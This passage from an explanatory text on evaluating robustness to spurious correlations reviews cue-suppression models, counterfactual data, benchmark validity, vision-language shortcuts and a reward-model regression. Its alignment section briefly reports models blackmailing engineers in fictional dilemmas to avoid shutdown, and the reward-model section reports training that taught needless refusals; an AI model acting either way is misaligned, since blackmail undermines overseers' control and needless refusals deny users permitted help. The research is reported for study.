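Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each cue has a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. In the toy data with borders, the weights are 1.73 for shape, 2.20 for the border and 2.94 for colour. For an image whose shape is right, the model is correct when this total is positive:

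total = weight of shape + weights of other cues that are right − weights of other cues that are wrong

When only the border is misleading, the total is 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.20, or about 2.5, and the model is right. If a method suppresses colour, the total becomes 1.73 − 2.20, or about −0.5, and the model is wrong. The border's weight has not changed, but shape alone is not enough to offset it.

When both cues mislead, suppressing colour moves the total from about −3.4 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as a method suppresses more cues, although accuracy on other groups can. A method doesn't have to suppress every cue, as long as the weight of the genuine feature exceeds the combined weight of the remaining cues.

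Alavi checked this on photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Cue suppressed | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Suppressing either cue raised worst-group accuracy by at least 19 points but lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on images where only the other cue misleads. These losses are much smaller than on UrbanCars, and many developers would accept them, but a table with only worst-group accuracy would not show them.

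The linear rule holds only approximately for deep networks. In a test with four artificial cues on pictures of cats and dogs, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes went in the predicted direction, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points in groups where the rule predicted no change. With eight cues, suppressing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading, so learning to ignore some cues did not make the network ignore the rest.

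Alavi also found that cues can mask a model's reliance on one another. When there were eight cues, changing one rarely altered a prediction, because the others outweighed it. A test that counted altered predictions detected no reliance on any cue in three of five runs. A set of shifts should therefore include one in which several cues fail together.

### Counterfactual edits that miss a genuine feature

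Counterfactual data can teach a model to ignore many cues that nobody has named, but they can also teach it to ignore genuine features, because an edit leaves most of these unchanged along with the biased cues. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating pizza, and an annotator turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children now appears with both labels, so it looks as uninformative as a biased cue. A model that learns to ignore the number will fail when another hypothesis mentions three children.

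Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove for a linear model that editing too small a share of the genuine features can be worse than editing none. They then trained RoBERTa on the NLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, sorted by type of edit. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited, and the baseline had 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Average accuracy over five runs, in percent, was:

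| Training edits | Test: replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Changed quantities | Changed negation | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

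Training on inserted words gained 4.4 points on new examples of that edit but lost 14.3 on changes of negation. Testing on inserted words alone would have made the method look successful. An average over several tests can also mislead. Training on replaced phrases averaged 72.8% over the six tests, compared with 72.7% for training on ordinary pairs, but it gained 4.4 points on deleted words and lost 3.1 on quantities. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because standard deviations between runs were often 2 to 5 points.

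These losses do not always occur. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, adding training examples with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Replacing one word with another is a broad category of edit, and it may change many of the features that matter in the other tests.

Joshi and He also found that including more types of edit, with the number of examples fixed, raised accuracy on MNLI, whose examples are unedited. Collecting more data of the same kind helped less. Counterfactual pairs beat ordinary SNLI pairs only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the pretrained model. With equal amounts of training data, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with counterfactual pairs and 59.7% with ordinary ones, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%.

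Editing can even strengthen a cue, as He noted for negation words. On MNLI pairs that contain such a word but are not contradictions, Joshi and He measured 55.7% accuracy after counterfactual training and 63.3% after ordinary training. Kaushik and colleagues' gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp text were all in sentiment classification, so they don't imply success in NLI.

### When benchmarks rank the methods differently

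Researchers often take their extra shifts from existing benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared worst-group accuracies for 22 methods and found that the methods rank differently on different benchmarks. In results from an earlier study, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in contexts such as grass, water or dim light. The methods' scores were about equally spread out on both benchmarks, so the difference in ranking is not due to one benchmark being too easy.

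Even the best method on Waterbirds is uncertain. LISA, which trains on mixtures of selected pairs of images, has the highest worst-group accuracy in Bell and colleagues' own summary table, at 87.0%. The disagreement about DFR comes from the published results, not from this table.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of its accuracy between groups.
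- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different scores. They measure the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between methods.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues define K, the task difficulty due to spurious correlation:

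K = log [P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM)]

X and Y are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is an ordinary model, and M_RW is the same network trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. If M_RW assigns a probability of 0.8 to an example's correct label and M_ERM assigns 0.4, the log ratio for that example is ln 2, or about 0.69. A high K means that discouraging the model from using the cue helps a lot on the worst group.

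K depends on how easily a particular network learns the cue and the task, as well as on the data, whereas bias magnitude and prevalence depend only on the data. Adding noise to Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K because the cue became harder to use, while adding noise to the birds raised it. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave almost the same values of K (r = 0.97).

For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues plotted its agreement with the others against the difference in K. They took the steepness of the decline as convergent validity. Some results were:

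| Benchmark | K | ERM failure (points) | Discriminative power (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

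They made two of these datasets as checks: Citybirds, which is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, where the network can hardly detect the cue (the continent). ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, meets none of the requirements. MNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet only the first two.

The first two requirements are sensible and easy to check, but Bell and colleagues set no threshold, and MetaShift passes with a discriminative power not far above ImageNetBG's. The evidence for the third is weaker. The two highest scores belong to Waterbirds and its near-copy, which were likely to agree with each other. Bell and colleagues also warn that K values from BERT and ResNet-50 are not comparable, which weakens the verdict on MNLI because most of the other benchmarks contain images.

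### The most similar benchmark or an average?

Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the developer's problem. The alternatives were the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO, and the one with the best average over valid benchmarks. That was ReSample, which draws examples from small groups more often. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

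| Developer's data | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert (chest x-rays) | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
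| Mean | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

The closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++. But its four outright wins were by about 1 point or less, while on MetaShift it scored 7.7 points below the average over valid benchmarks. MetaShift's closest benchmark was Colored MNIST, which was not very close to it, with a K of 0.80 compared with 0.18. Averaging over valid benchmarks has the highest mean, but the differences are small and eight datasets are too few to establish which approach is better.

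Calculating K also requires group labels and two training runs on the developer's own data. With the same labels, the developer could try a few methods directly. A reasonable compromise is to use valid benchmarks to shortlist methods and then compare them on the actual problem. Group DRO, ReSample, reweighting and CRT (which retrains the classifier on balanced data) would be good candidates, because they combined high typical accuracy with little variation between benchmarks.

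### Unseen correlations in vision-language models

Training large pretrained models on many different cues may also teach them to resist new ones. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with multiple-choice questions about images. They started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading association, such as taking an umbrella on a sunny day as a sign of rain. For each candidate association, they generated images with and without the misleading feature. They kept the 124 correlations for which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Each correlation has one original question and ten synthetic images.

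They divided the data by type of correlation, so that none of the types in the test appeared in fine-tuning. For Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, accuracy in percent was:

| Fine-tuning data | Original questions with unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original misleading questions | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 |
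| Synthetic misleading images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The gain of 43 points is far too large to be due to chance, even with only about 25 original questions in each test. It did not come from fine-tuning in general, since ordinary questions gave no gain. The effect therefore extended beyond the correlations in the training data.

What the model learned is less clear. Yang and colleagues suggest that it learned to use the whole scene, and that its drop in performance on ordinary questions shows how much it had relied on shortcuts. Another explanation is that it learned to avoid the answer suggested by the most prominent object. That rule would help on every misleading question, whatever the correlation, and hurt when the obvious answer is right. Inverted guessing exploited VQA-CP in a similar way. The synthetic images without the misleading feature could help to separate the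 two explanations, but Yang and colleagues leave them out of their main fine-tuning results.

### A reward model with a hidden regression

A single benchmark score may combine several kinds of shift. Wang and colleagues' reward model gained 14.2 points on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The gain on hard comparisons was 36.0 points for chat questions but only 0.3 for code. Accuracy fell most on safety questions that a model should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2% when the correct answer had the richer style.

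The training weights showed much of the cause. In these questions, the better answer is usually a full response and the worse one a short refusal. The training data contained 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. The method gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. It gave 27% of them a negative weight, which Wang and colleagues implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The method had therefore taught the model to favour needless refusals while discouraging long answers.

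Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One reset the weights of those pairs to 1. The other set separate targets for five subject areas instead of one target for the whole benchmark. The changes from ordinary training, in points, were:

| Version | Hard comparisons | Safety questions to answer, easy comparisons | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | +14.2 | −44.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
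| Refusal pairs reset | +14.6 | −13.3 | – | −1.4 |
| Separate targets | +10.2 | −1.7 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

Separate targets nearly removed the regression and improved the overall score, but they tripled the loss on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different questions. Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose the settings, so, like RM-Bench, it was not fully independent of the method.

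### Training on cases like the test

A similar problem arises in alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic had found that models sometimes behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to correct this in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so someone who saw only the test score might have concluded that the problem was solved.

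Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training situations were very different from those in the test. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. When the training data differ from the test, a good score is better evidence of general improvement, because the model cannot get it just by learning the form of the test. The same reasoning applies to experiments on a single biased cue.

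### Choosing the shifts and reporting them

The following procedure needs only a few test sets:

1. Choose the two or three cues most likely to fail in use. Make a shift for each one, leaving the others as they are in the standard data.
2. Add a test set in which all of these cues fail together.
3. Add data from another source, chosen without a particular cue in mind.
4. Check that ordinary training does worse on at least some groups in the tests that target cues.
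5. Keep at least one shift out of both the design and the tuning of the method.
6. Decide in advance how large a loss on any one test would rule the method out.
7. Report the accuracy of the method and the baseline on every test, and on any subsets that matter in use.

The shifts in step 1 show whether a model has swapped one known cue for another, and the joint shift in step 2 exposes cues that hide one another. Step 3 adds shifts in which unknown cues may also stop predicting the label. Existing datasets for the same task can provide these shifts, as in the grid of three preference datasets for reward models. Near-copies such as Waterbirds and Citybirds should count as one shift, or they will dominate any average.

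A summary should report the largest loss alongside the average change. For the toy model that follows shape, accuracy rises by an average of 3.3 points over the three shifts, but it falls on two of them, by as much as 5 points. Standard accuracy also falls, by 12.4 points. Whether these losses are acceptable depends on how often the cues will fail together in use, and weighting the shifts equally in the average amounts to assuming that they are equally common.

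With many tests, some apparent losses will be due to chance. If a method has no effect and researchers test it on ten independent shifts at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one significant result is about 40%. They can adjust the significance threshold for the number of tests, or repeat the training with new random seeds and check whether the loss reappears.
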